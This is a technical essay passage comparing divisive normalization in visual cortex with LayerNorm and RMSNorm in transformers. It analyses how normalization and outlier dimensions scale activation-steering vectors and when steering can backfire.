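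Here λ is the strength of the injected activity, p is how much that activity excites the site, q is how much it adds to the divisor, and c₅₀ corresponds to σ. The equation accounted for 96.4 percent of the variance on average across 103 sites. Cutting the laser power from 100 to 25 milliwatts reduced both activation and suppression, and lowering λ from 1 to 0.54 was enough to capture the change.

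In this equation, injected activity raises responses below p/q and lowers responses above it. Stronger injection brings the response closer to p/q but never changes the direction of the effect. For example, with p = 0.5, q = 1, c₅₀ⁿ = 1 and λ = 4, a response of 0.20 rises to 0.43 and a response of 0.80 falls to 0.67. Nassi and colleagues fitted an equation of the same form to their units. As it predicts, stronger light produced more facilitation at low contrast and more suppression at high contrast.

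Other experiments found less normalization, or none. *Feedforward Inhibition Allows Input Summation to Vary in Recurrent Cortical Networks* reports that when light activated excitatory neurons in mouse V1, the added input summed linearly, as it had in an earlier experiment on tree shrews. The paper suggests that normalization might depend partly on the thalamus or on feedback from other areas, which light in the cortex can bypass, or on how active the network is. The connections between excitatory and inhibitory cells could also determine whether inputs add or divide.

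The light in most of these experiments excited whichever neurons carried the protein, regardless of what they responded to. That resembles adding a random vector more than adding a steering vector. Wang, Palmigiano and colleagues came closer to steering by aiming their light at columns of ferret V1 that preferred a particular orientation. They observed less suppression when they stimulated the columns for the orthogonal orientation with light, possibly because much of the usual suppression arises before signals reach the cortex. Their light also excited inhibitory cells, which makes the comparison with Nassi and colleagues less direct.

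An average over many neurons can hide the effects of injected activity. In *Mechanisms underlying reshuffling of visual responses by optogenetic stimulation*, Sanzeni, Palmigiano and colleagues (2022) found that stimulating excitatory neurons strongly changed the activity of single neurons in both mice and monkeys. If some neurons gain about as much activity as others lose, the average barely changes. Injected activity can also interfere with what an animal sees. In *Similar neural and perceptual masking effects of low-power optogenetic stimulation*, Chen, Benvenuti and colleagues (2022) found that weak light in monkey V1 masked visual stimuli similarly in perception and in neural activity.

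*Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* reports that silencing a local group of excitatory cells in monkey V1 also had mixed effects on activity in neighbouring columns, ranging from full suppression to full facilitation. In the paper's computational model, differences in the strength of local connections produce this range, and the paper suggests that the circuitry behind normalization is responsible.

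### How experimenters tell division from subtraction

Experimenters measure the whole response curve with and without the suppressing input to tell whether the signal was divided or subtracted from, since a lower response alone could come from either. The table compares three kinds of suppression, using the equation with the same values of n, σ and γ as in the example of units A and B. The normalization column adds a mask with a drive of 2.

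| Drive | No suppression | Normalization | Subtracting 0.30 | Halving the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

Normalization by a mask removes two thirds of the response at a drive of 1 but very little at a drive of 8, because a strong enough drive outweighs the mask. Subtraction would instead remove the same amount at every drive, and halving would remove the same share. The mask has the same effect as dividing every drive by 2.24 (the square root of 5), so on a logarithmic axis the response curve keeps its shape and shifts to the right.

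Measurements at one drive would not distinguish normalization, subtraction and halving. At a drive of 2, they leave responses of 0.44, 0.50 and 0.40, which are too close to tell apart in noisy neural recordings. Measurements at weak drives can also mislead, because firing rates cannot fall below zero and an almost silent neuron's rate can drop only slightly.

Sato and colleagues found the stretched curve at sites where the injected activity had only a suppressive effect. The normalization equation fitted Nassi and colleagues' data significantly better (p = 0.007) than a model in which light added or subtracted a fixed amount at each intensity. In a smaller experiment with a protein that silences neurons, the two models fitted nine units about equally well. Ingram, King and Crowder (2019), in *Divisive Inhibition Prevails During Simultaneous Optogenetic Activation of All Interneuron Subtypes*,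 used a more direct method, activating all the main types of inhibitory neuron in mouse V1 at once. The combined effect on excitatory neurons was consistently divisive.

In language models, a response curve alone may not show whether a signal was reduced by subtraction or by division. In the self-repair example from Rushing and Nanda, subtraction leaves 0.3x, the same result as dividing by about 3.3, whatever the size of x. Measuring an unrelated signal can distinguish the two, because only a shared divisor would also shrink that signal.

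### Proposed circuits

The equation doesn't specify a mechanism, and neuroscientists have proposed several. One is shunting inhibition, in which inhibitory synapses open channels in a neuron's membrane and make it leakier. By Ohm's law, an input current I produces a voltage V = I/g, where g is the membrane's conductance, so the same input produces a smaller voltage when the membrane is leakier. But blocking a major type of inhibitory receptor in V1 left contrast saturation and suppression by a mask intact, so shunting inhibition cannot be the whole explanation there.

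Another candidate is synaptic depression, in which a heavily used synapse becomes less effective. This could explain why a mask weakens the response to a grating if both signals pass through the same synapses. It less easily explains suppression by stimuli surrounding a neuron's patch of the visual field, because their signals reach the neuron by other routes.

Normalization can also come from less amplification instead of more suppression. In Heeger and Zemlianova (2020), in *A recurrent circuit implements normalization, simulating the dynamics of V1 activity*, excitatory cells feed part of their output back to themselves. If a fraction f comes back, the response v to an input z settles where v = z + fv, which gives

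v = z / (1 − f)

Feeding back 99 percent of the output would multiply the input by 100, and feeding back none would leave it unchanged. A second group of cells reduces f, the fraction fed back, as the pool's activity grows. In the simulations, the circuit amplified low-contrast inputs about 100 times and left high-contrast inputs almost unchanged. The full circuit's steady state under a constant input matches the normalization equation exactly.

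A loop needs time to settle, so this kind of gain control should be weakest at the start. Heeger (1993) showed that model cells with normalization begin with a burst of activity, which is shorter at high contrast than at low contrast. The gain control may also have an aftereffect once the input stops. Nassi and colleagues found that 62 of the 160 units that had responded to light fired less than normal just after it went off. *Inferring neural circuit properties from optogenetic stimulation*, a follow-up to that experiment, describes this suppression as consistent with a strong inhibitory response to the excited neurons. A normalization layer in a transformer has no such delay, because it computes its divisor from the current vector and applies it in the same step.

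### Predictions for steering and limits of the model

If a language model controlled its gain as the cortex seems to, an added vector should have these effects:

- The vector and the prompt together should have less effect than the sum of their separate effects, even when neither is near a ceiling.
- The same vector should raise responses that are low without steering and lower some that are high. For a given prompt, a larger steering strength should not change the direction of the effect.
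- Signals unrelated to the vector should shrink by a common factor, so the ratios between them should stay the same.
- A strong prompt should make the vector less effective, and a larger steering strength should restore much of its effect.

Experimenters would need to test these predictions on internal activations, because softmax competition between tokens can produce several of the same patterns at the output without any gain control inside the model. The predictions also assume that normalization affects all members of a pool equally, but its strength varies among cortical neurons. Zayyad, Maunsell and MacLean (2023), in *Normalization in mouse primary visual cortex*, found this variation in awake mice, with a spread similar to that in cats and macaques. *Mechanistic basis of dynamic and heterogeneous divisive normalization in visual cortex* links the variation partly to differences among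 neurons in the balance of excitation and inhibition. The paper also found that suppression of one type of inhibitory neuron weakened briefly, so the strength of normalization can vary over time.

The close fits are weaker evidence than they look, because a flexible equation can describe both summation and suppression without identifying what causes either. Nassi and colleagues fitted seven parameters to 24 average responses per unit, and their equation explained 82 percent of the variance. Sato and colleagues measured only three to five contrasts per site and chose p and q separately for each site, which makes a figure like 96.4 percent easier to reach. The successful prediction at a second laser power is more persuasive because only λ could change in that test.

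The fitted parameters also have no settled biological meaning. The drive that light adds may not reflect the activity of excitatory neurons, and the amount it adds to the divisor may not reflect the activity of inhibitory ones. When Nassi and colleagues silenced excitatory neurons, which should also have reduced the input to inhibitory neurons, the fitted divisor rose in seven of nine units.

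## How normalization layers scale an added vector

The formulas for normalization layers closely resemble the equation for V1, and they are simple enough that we can calculate exactly how an added vector changes before it enters the next layer.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Transformers use two main kinds of normalization layer. For a token's vector x with m coordinates, LayerNorm subtracts the mean coordinate μ and divides by the standard deviation:

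LayerNorm(x)_i = g_i (x_i − μ) / √(ε + (1/m) Σ_k (x_k − μ)²) + t_i

The model learns a weight g_i and an offset t_i for each coordinate, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm (root mean square normalization) leaves out the mean and usually the offset:

RMSNorm(x)_i = g_i x_i / √(ε + (1/m) Σ_k x_k²)

Many recent language models use RMSNorm, including the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Squaring its formula gives

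RMSNorm(x)_i² = m g_i² x_i² / (mε + Σ_k x_k²)

This is the standard equation for V1 with n = 2, σ² = mε and γ = m g_i². The terms compare as follows:

| Term | V1 | RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The drive D_j, to a power of about 2 | The coordinate x_i, with its sign |
| Pool | A group of neurons, often with unequal weights | All coordinates of one token, with equal weights |
| Constant in the divisor | σ, which matters at low contrast | ε, which is negligible for ordinary activations |
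| Scale of the output | γ, the largest possible response | g_i, a learned weight for each coordinate |

The biggest difference between normalization in V1 and RMSNorm is the constant added in the denominator. In V1, σ is large enough that normalization barely reduces responses to weak gratings, whereas ε in RMSNorm is so small that doubling every coordinate of the input leaves the output unchanged. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes all normalized vectors as lying on an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere whose size and shape depend on the learned weights. Steering can only move a normalized vector to another point on that ellipsoid.

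*Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) plots the outputs of LayerNorm against its inputs in image and speech models. In deeper layers, the points form an S-shaped curve that squashes extreme values, as a saturating neuron does. This curve appears only when many tokens share one plot. The points for any single token lie on a straight line, which is flatter for tokens with a wider range of values. Within a token, normalization therefore doesn't shrink large coordinates more than small ones, although one very large coordinate can inflate the divisor and shrink all the others, as *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) shows for video models.

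### How much of the addition gets through

Suppose the residual stream h has length 100 and an experimenter adds a perpendicular vector of length α. The new length is √(‖h‖² + α²). Leaving out the learned weights and the constant factor √m, the two parts have these sizes after normalization:

addition = α / √(‖h‖² + α²)

original content = ‖h‖ / √(‖h‖² + α²)

| α | Addition, with the old divisor | Addition, normalized | Original content, normalized |
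|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 300 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

After normalization, the squared length of the added vector is α²/(‖h‖² + α²). This has the same form as a V1 neuron's contrast response curve, with n = 2 and the length of the residual stream, ‖h‖, in place of the saturation constant σ, which RMSNorm otherwise lacks. If the stream is twice as long, the added vector must also be twice as long to have the same effect.

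In V1, the exponent makes weak inputs disproportionately ineffective. The normalized addition is the square root of the V1 curve, so at low strength it is almost exactly α/‖h‖, which is linear in α. At α = 10, the change in the divisor reduces the addition by half a percent. Normalization therefore creates no range of low strengths in which steering does nothing.

At high strength, raising α further shrinks the original content more than it increases the addition. Tripling α from 100 to 300 raises the addition from 0.71 to 0.95 and cuts the original content from 0.71 to 0.32. Experiments can reach the start of this decline. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tested strengths from 0 to 1 times the length of the stream, and at 1 a perpendicular vector reduces the original content to 0.71.

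Real steering vectors are not always perpendicular to the stream. If θ is the angle between them, the new length is

√(‖h‖² + 2α‖h‖ cos θ + α²)

Adding a vector that points partly against the stream can make the stream shorter. With cos θ = −0.5 and α = 50, the stream's length falls from 100 to 87 and the gain rises by 15 percent, so normalization amplifies the stream's contents. The length of an added vector alone does not determine whether normalization weakens it, so an experimenter has to measure the divisor.

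*Chaos in reason* (2026) gives the rule for very small additions. Normalization removes the part of the addition that lies along h, because that part only changes the length of h, and divides the rest by the size of h. Removing that part leaves a vector at 60 degrees to h with 87 percent of its length. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) notes that the error in such approximations grows with the square of the addition's size. The rule leaves out the shrinkage of the original content, which in the perpendicular example is 0.5 percent at α = 10 and 1.9 percent at α = 20.

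### How division alone can cause a backfire

A later part of the model, such as a neuron in an MLP, responds to the normalized stream along some direction w. Its input, here called the readout, is

readout = w·(h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖ = (a + αb) / √(c + 2dα + eα²)

The letters stand for five numbers:

- a = w·h is the support for the behaviour that the prompt already provides.
- b = w·v is the support that the steering vector adds per unit of strength.
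- c = ‖h‖² and e = ‖v‖² are the squared lengths of the stream and the vector.
- d = h·v measures their overlap, and is zero if they are perpendicular.

The slope of the readout has the same sign as (bc − ad) − α(ae − bd), so the readout turns at

α = (bc − ad) / (ae − bd)

With a = 10, b = 1, c = 100, d = 0 and e = 25, the readout is 1.00 without steering. It peaks at 1.02 when α = 0.4, returns to 1.00 by α = 0.83 and falls to 0.56 at α = 5. The vector supports the behaviour at every strength, but beyond the peak the growing divisor reduces the prompt's contribution by more than the vector's contribution grows. If the divisor had stayed at its unsteered value, the readout at α = 5 would have been 1.50.

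The reason is easier to see as a rotation. A normalized stream has a fixed length, so the readout depends on how closely the stream points along w. Steering turns the stream towards v. If the stream starts out nearly aligned with w, a small turn can bring it closer, but a larger turn carries it past. This is why the problem mainly affects behaviours that the model already favours. The next table keeps the same steering vector and changes only the prompt's support a:

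| α | a = 10 | a = 1 | a = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| 0.4 | 1.02 | 0.14 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.18 | −0.36 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Very large | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

All three readouts end at 0.20, which is what the steering vector would produce alone. Steering raises the readout at every strength shown for a prompt with little support for the behaviour, but lowers it at most strengths for a prompt with strong support. For a perpendicular vector that supports the behaviour, the readout peaks when the addition's length, as a fraction of the stream's length, equals the vector's own readout divided by the prompt's readout. With a = 10 that fraction is 0.2, well within the strengths that experimenters use. With a = 1 it is 2, where the text would probably already be incoherent.

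The equation that Sato and colleagues fitted to V1 also pulls every response towards a fixed value, but in that equation a stronger injection never reverses the effect. In a normalization layer, a stronger injection can reverse the effect, because the divisor barely changes while α is small and then grows almost in proportion to α.

If v and h overlap, the readout can fall as soon as α rises above zero. With d = 12 and the other numbers as before, the readout drops to 0.98 at α = 0.4, even though w·v is still positive. The part of v that promotes the behaviour lies entirely along h, where normalization removes it, and the rest of v points slightly against w. A positive dot product between a steering vector and a readout direction therefore doesn't guarantee that adding a small amount of the vector will raise the readout.

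Such a backfire is limited in size. Suppose the difference between the logits of two possible next tokens is 4 times the readout. Without steering, the favoured token has a probability of 98 percent. This falls to 90 percent at α = 5 and approaches 69 percent as α grows without limit. It never falls below 50 percent, because dividing a positive logit difference by a larger number leaves it positive. Normalization at the output can therefore make a model less certain of the intended token, but if the prompt and the vector both favour that token over its rival, it cannot make the rival the more likely of the two. A reversal requires another mechanism between the steered layer and the output, such as a neuron that outputs zero when its input drops below a threshold.

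### Very large steering strengths

The formulas also explain why the prompt stops mattering at unlimited strength, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove as their Proposition 4.1. Every layer after the steered one adds its output to the stream, so the final stream is

h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is the sum of everything the later layers write. Each of these layers works from normalized vectors, which stay on their ellipsoids however large α becomes, so R(α) cannot exceed some fixed size. The term αv has no such limit, and eventually it dwarfs both h and R(α). The final normalization then divides by a length that comes almost entirely from the steering vector, and the logits approach

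W Norm(v)

where W is the matrix that turns the stream into logits. For large negative strengths, they approach W Norm(−v). The prompt influences the output only through h and R(α), so its influence disappears. The proof requires v to be nonzero at every token position, and with LayerNorm it must still be nonzero after the subtraction of its mean.

The proof also limits how much later layers can counteract a steering vector. Any correction they make is part of R(α), which has a maximum size, so a large enough α will always overcome it. These corrections can therefore explain weak steering at moderate values of α, but not at arbitrarily large ones.

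Text usually breaks down long before the limit applies. In *They Infer What You Meant*, it broke down when the steering vector was 1.5 times as long as the average activation. A perpendicular vector of that length leaves the original content at 55 percent of its normalized size, so much of the information about the prompt should still reach the next layer. Something besides the loss of that information probably contributes to the breakdown. One possible factor is that the steered activations may be unlike any that occurred in training.

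### Growth of the stream with depth

The residual stream usually grows longer from layer to layer, which dilutes an added vector even if nothing opposes it. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains this growth with a short derivation. If L layers have each written an independent random vector of length 1, the squared lengths add up and the stream is about √L long. After 4 layers, the next vector of length 1 is about half as long as the stream, and after 100 layers it is about a tenth as long. To have the same influence, later layers must write longer vectors, which lengthens the stream further.

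Real layers compute their outputs from the stream, so the outputs tend to point partly along it, which makes its norm grow faster. In *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), ordinary models reached norms up to 120 times as large as those of models designed to avoid this growth. Kan and colleagues derived upper bounds on the norm in trained transformers. For the usual arrangement, trained with a penalty on large weights, the bound grows exponentially with the number of layers. For models that also normalize each layer's output, such as Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, it grows only linearly.

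Suppose an experimenter adds a vector of length 20 to a stream of length 100, which then grows by 4.5 percent per layer, roughly the rate in GPT-2 XL. After 30 layers, the stream is about 375 long, and the vector has fallen from 20 percent of the stream's length to about 5 percent. This decline fails the change test for gain control, because the stream also grows this way without steering. The growth also dilutes the content already in the stream when the experimenter added the vector, so it does not favour the unsteered behaviour over the steered one.

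The vector's share of the stream also predicts its effect poorly, because later layers respond to the vector by writing new content. Sinii and colleagues took a vector they had trained for the second-to-last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and added it after the last layer instead. Accuracy dropped, so part of the vector's benefit came from how the last layer processed it. When the vector skipped only that layer's attention, it kept more than half of its benefit, which suggests the MLP was the main contributor.

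Because the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, steering a later layer usually requires a larger α. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) reports this for steering verb tense and aspect in a Llama and a Qwen model. The models' own representation of tense also grew with depth, staying roughly constant relative to the stream's norm. The larger α therefore compensates for a difference in scale, and there is no sign that later layers counteract the added vector more strongly. Wu and colleagues note that the norm also grows with model size.

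A steering vector that lengthens the stream reduces the influence of every later layer. The length of a layer's output depends on its normalized input, so it does not grow with the stream. A layer that writes a perpendicular vector of length 20 turns a stream of length 100 by 11 degrees. If steering with α = 300 has lengthened the stream to 316, the same output turns it by less than 4 degrees. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* argues that a layer can match the length of the stream only on average across tokens, because normalization removes each token's length. On tokens with an unusually long stream, the layer's output is too small. Corrections by later layers therefore have less effect as the steering vector gets longer, whereas gain control would have to increase their effect to explain weak steering.

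The influence of later layers also depends on their position in the model. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured the size of each layer's output relative to the size of the stream in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten mathematics problems. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. Skipping a layer in the second half also changed the computations of later layers much less than skipping one in the first half. Later layers therefore probably interfere less with a vector added in the second half, but the vector also has fewer chances to cause further changes.

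### Normalization after the removal of attention heads

The best measurements of a divisor that responds to an intervention come from the experiments in which Rushing and Nanda removed attention heads. For a head in the last layer, they derived

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

where S is the divisor before the removal and S′ the divisor after it. If the removal shortens the stream, S/S′ is greater than 1 and the first term amplifies the existing logits, which makes up for part of the loss.

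Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of the Pythia-160M head described earlier and measured the change in the divisor. It fell on 91 percent of the tokens examined when they substituted the head's output on unrelated text, on 99 percent when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zeros. They suggest that other parts of the model are predicting the same token, so the head's output overlaps with the rest of the stream and removing it shortens the stream considerably.

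Small changes in the divisor matter because they affect all the logits at once. If S/S′ is 1.02 and two tokens are 10 logits apart, the gap widens by 0.2, which is large compared with a single head's contribution. Zeroing the output of another head could even raise the logit of the correct token, which that head had been supporting. This head was in the last attention layer of a model whose attention and MLP run in parallel, so only the normalization could have compensated. Rushing and Nanda conclude that this kind of repair is a side effect of the mathematics and doesn't require a mechanism learned in training to repair damage.

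The same formula applies, with the signs reversed, to a vector added just before the final normalization. Suppose the vector is perpendicular to the stream and a fifth as long, so that S/S′ is 0.98. If the intended token leads its rival by 10 logits, the larger divisor cuts that lead by 0.2. If the vector directly adds 0.15 to the lead, the net effect is a loss of about 0.05. This is the turning-point calculation in terms of logits. A weak vector can therefore backfire slightly on a prompt where the model is already confident, though it is not known whether this happens often.

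### Steering with frozen or missing normalization

No one appears to have published a steering experiment with frozen divisors. *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested a similar method, which treated the mean and standard deviation as constants when computing updates to a model's weights. This made results worse on six of eight datasets. But the model still recalculated both values for every input, so an added vector would have changed the divisor as usual.

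The other method is to add the vector and then scale the stream back to its old length. This keeps the norm constant, but it shrinks both the addition and the original content by the same factor that normalization would have applied, so the next layer receives the same normalized input as with plain addition. Consistent with this, *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* found that the two methods behaved very similarly across steering strengths. A frozen divisor would instead leave the addition at full size, as in the second column of the table for α = 10, 100 and 300.

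The formulas also help interpret an experiment in which Sinii and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by training a vector placed after a normalization layer. Division by a large number probably did not cause the loss, because training could have lengthened the vectors placed before that layer to compensate. However, a longer vector also shrinks the original content, and no vector added before the layer can move the layer's output off the ellipsoid. A vector added after the layer can do so without shrinking anything. The recovery could therefore come from escaping the fixed length or from bypassing the learned weights, and only the first would support the architectural version of the gain control explanation.

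Another test would be to apply the same steering vectors to a GPT-2 model with and without LayerNorm. If steering weakened or backfired equally in both versions, normalization would be an unlikely cause. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 models as large as GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). If a constant replaces the divisor, the addition that reaches a layer grows linearly with α, and the shared divisor can no longer cause a backfire. The proof of Proposition 4.1 also fails, because nothing limits the inputs to later layers.

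Zhu and colleagues trained models with a different replacement, called Dynamic Tanh (DyT):

DyT(x)_i = g_i tanh(s x_i) + t_i

DyT replaces RMSNorm's division with tanh(sx), where s is a learned number and tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. "Transformers without Normalization" compares Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each trained on 200 billion tokens, once with RMSNorm and once with DyT. At every size, the two versions had the same average score on 15 tasks, and their training losses differed by at most 0.01. These closely matched pairs would suit a steering comparison well, but no published work appears to have steered them.

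DyT squashes each coordinate separately, without a shared divisor. With s = 0.5, raising a coordinate from 0 to 1 increases its tanh by 0.46, while raising it from 4 to 5 increases it by only 0.02. Steering could still lose strength in coordinates that are already large, but adding to one coordinate would leave the others unchanged. If a shared divisor makes steering backfire on prompts that already favour the behaviour, this should happen less often in the DyT version. Very strong steering would still erase the prompt, because every coordinate that the vector changes would end up near −1 or 1. Cross-entropy would therefore level off at large α in both versions, so experimenters would need to compare them at moderate strengths.

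## Outlier dimensions and neurons that set the norm

In the examples so far, many coordinates contributed to the length of the residual stream. In real language models, one or two coordinates can account for most of it, and so largely determine the divisor in each normalization layer. Some models also have neurons whose main effect is to lengthen the stream just before the output. These coordinates and neurons are the two candidates for the learned version of the gain control explanation.

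### How one coordinate can set the divisor

An outlier dimension is a coordinate that is far larger than the others on nearly all tokens. Massive activations are extreme values in a few coordinates on a few tokens, usually including the first. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports both in a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. On the first token, the values of coordinates 1423 and 1806 exceeded 1,000, and coordinate 1423 was also unusually large on most other tokens. OpenAI's GPT-OSS had outlier dimensions but no massive activations.

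The divisor depends on squares, so a coordinate ten times as large as another counts a hundred times as much. Suppose the ordinary content of the stream (everything except the outlier) has length 40 and the outlier is 300. An experimenter adds a vector of length 40, perpendicular to both. The table leaves out the learned weights and the constant factor √m, as before:

| | Without the outlier | With the outlier |
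|---|---|---|
| Stream length before the addition | 40.0 | 302.7 |
| Stream length after the addition | 56.6 | 305.3 |
| Increase in the divisor | 41% | 0.9% |
| Ordinary content, normalized, before | 1.00 | 0.132 |
| Ordinary content, normalized, after | 0.71 | 0.131 |
| Addition, normalized | 0.71 | 0.131 |

The outlier shrinks everything else to about 13 percent of the size it would otherwise have. Later layers learned their weights with the outlier present, so they can compensate for the smaller scale. The outlier also keeps the steering vector from shrinking the ordinary content much further, because adding the vector now barely changes the divisor.

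This gives RMSNorm something it otherwise lacks. If O is the size of the outlier, any other coordinate becomes

RMSNorm(x)_i² = m g_i² x_i² / (O² + Σ_k x_k²)

where the sum runs over the ordinary coordinates and the tiny constant ε is left out. O² stands where σⁿ stands in the equation for V1, so a steady outlier works like the constant σ and keeps gain control weak until the other coordinates become large. Without the outlier, a vector of length 19 is enough to shrink the ordinary content by 10 percent. With it, the vector must have length 147, more than three times the length of the ordinary content.

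A steady outlier also makes it harder for division alone to cause a backfire. In the earlier example with a = 10 and a stream of length 10, the readout peaked at α = 0.4. If that stream also contains an outlier of 75 that the readout ignores, the peak moves to about α = 23. The added vector is then more than 11 times as long as the ordinary content, and the text would probably have collapsed at a much lower α.

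But the outlier also removes a protection, because without it normalization would keep the total length of what the next layer reads constant. When the outlier is present, the addition increases that length from 0.132 for the ordinary content alone to 0.185 for the two together, or by 40 percent. This might contribute to incoherent text at high steering strengths, though nobody seems to have tested it.

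### Outlier-driven rescaling

Qiu and colleagues argue that outliers serve to control the scale of all the other coordinates by raising the divisor. They call this outlier-driven rescaling. The outlier itself contributes little to the next layer, because the model learns a very small weight for it. In one model, the learned weight for the outlier, coordinate 304, fell as low as 0.004, while most other weights stayed close to 1.

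They prove a bound on the size of the normalized vector. Let r be the outlier's size as a fraction of the stream's length, g_max the largest learned weight, and q the outlier's weight as a fraction of g_max. Then

root mean square of the output ≤ g_max √((1 − r²) + q²r²)

The division gives every vector the same length. The outlier coordinate holds a share r² of each vector's squared length, which its small learned weight shrinks to almost nothing, and the ordinary coordinates hold the remaining 1 − r². In the example above, r = 0.991 and q = 0.004, so the bound is 0.132 g_max. Doubling the outlier to 600 lowers the bound to 0.067 g_max. If the outlier's weight were as large as the others (q = 1), the bound would be g_max for any outlier size, so the rescaling depends on the small weight.

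To test whether models need this mechanism, Qiu and colleagues trained versions of a 2-billion-parameter model on 120 billion tokens. In some versions they clipped the stream, capping any value above a threshold at that threshold. In others they used gated attention, which can reduce the attention output directly by multiplying it by factors computed from the input.

| Model | Largest activation | Final loss |
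|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Baseline, clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Baseline, clipped at 100 or 10 | – | Training diverged |
| DyT instead of RMSNorm | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention, DyT | 32 | 2.041 |
| Gated attention, PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention, GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

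PreAffine multiplies each coordinate by a learned number before the normalization:

PreAffine(x) = RMSNorm(u ⊙ x)

Here u is a learned vector and ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The stream no longer needs to carry an outlier, because u can create one just before RMSNorm computes the divisor. In a larger model, u reached 7.19 for one coordinate, but the weight applied to it after the division was only 0.06, so the model had learned to enlarge the coordinate for the divisor and then shrink it.

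GatedNorm instead multiplies each normalized coordinate by a factor between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from the normalized vector. In a 24-billion-parameter model, it raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8. A simpler version with one factor per token reduced the outliers about as much but performed close to the baseline. These results are the best evidence that outliers serve to rescale the stream, because models relied on outliers less when they had another way to rescale it.

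The clipping results support the weaker conclusion that outlier dimensions seem useful, but a model can do nearly as well without them. Clipping at 100 or less ruined training only in models with ordinary attention, where it also removed the massive activations on the first token. With gated attention, clipping at 10 raised the loss by just 0.003.

### Whether models need the outliers

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that massive activations and attention sinks (tokens that receive much attention regardless of meaning) can each be suppressed without harming performance. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The standard design had a perplexity of 10.1 and a largest activation of 3,818. Adding a second normalization after each attention or MLP block reduced perplexity to 9.8 and the largest activation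 to 520, but left attention sinks almost unchanged. DyT reduced the largest activation to 153 at a perplexity of 10.0, and attention sinks became more common.

Much of this is compatible with Qiu and colleagues' results. Sun and colleagues studied massive activations on a few tokens, whereas the rescaling argument mainly concerns coordinates that are large on nearly all tokens. Sun and colleagues also reported perplexity to one decimal place, and a rise in loss of 0.006 would change a perplexity of 10.1 by only 0.06.

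The DyT results are harder to reconcile. Qiu and colleagues found a loss 0.25 higher with DyT, which means a perplexity about 29 percent higher, but neither Sun and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues found such an increase. One possible reason is the learning rate, which sets how much training changes the weights at each step. Qiu and colleagues trained their baseline at 0.0043, but plain DyT was stable only at 0.0005. Sun and colleagues used 0.0003 for their baseline. Outliers may therefore matter more for fast, stable training than for what the finished model can do.

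Outliers also return when designers give a model an alternative that does not serve the same function. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes small models with a separate, protected channel for the output. At 290 million parameters, the outlier in that channel was still present, though weaker than in an ordinary model. Normalizing the queries and keys, the vectors from which attention computes its scores, did suppress the outliers.

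A third account attributes massive activations to training. Training adjusts a model's weights using gradients, which measure how a small change in each value would affect the loss. It computes these backwards, from the output to the input. Because many later tokens attend to an attention sink, their gradients all flow back to it. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) found in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* that gradients at the first token were typically 10 to 100 times as large as the average for the next 31 tokens.

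RMSNorm scales a gradient passing back through it by at most the largest learned weight divided by the root mean square of the input. A massive activation increases that root mean square and so weakens the gradient. To test whether this is why massive activations develop, Chen and colleagues trained a model while reducing some gradients at the sink, without changing the forward computation. The massive activations shrank considerably, but the attention sinks remained. Models can therefore develop massive activations in response to a problem during training, and any effect on steering may be a by-product.

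That effect could still be large at the affected tokens, because the derivative that shrinks gradients in the backward pass also shrinks the effect of small additions in the forward pass. Sun and colleagues found that normalization turns tokens with massive activations into nearly the same vector, whatever else those tokens contain. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 attention and MLP blocks, the fourth block writes the massive activations and the 62nd cancels them. Between those two blocks, a steering vector added at the first token therefore barely changes the normalized input to each block. This matters little if the experimenter also steers all the other tokens.

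### Fixed gain and reactive gain

If an outlier stays at 300 whatever the experimenter adds, the gain is fixed and fails the change test. To weaken steering as gain control does, the outlier would have to grow when the experimenter adds the vector. In the example, it would have to grow from 300 to about 603 to halve the size of the addition that reaches the next layer.

Nobody seems to have measured whether steering changes outliers in this way. The evidence from training suggests a mostly fixed gain, because the same coordinates are large on nearly all tokens and the constant vector u in PreAffine can serve much of the same function. GatedNorm, which computes its factors from the input, did better than PreAffine, so some variation between tokens may be useful. But a gain that varies between tokens does not necessarily respond to a steering vector. An experimenter could test whether it does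 by recording the outlier coordinates at the same tokens with and without steering.

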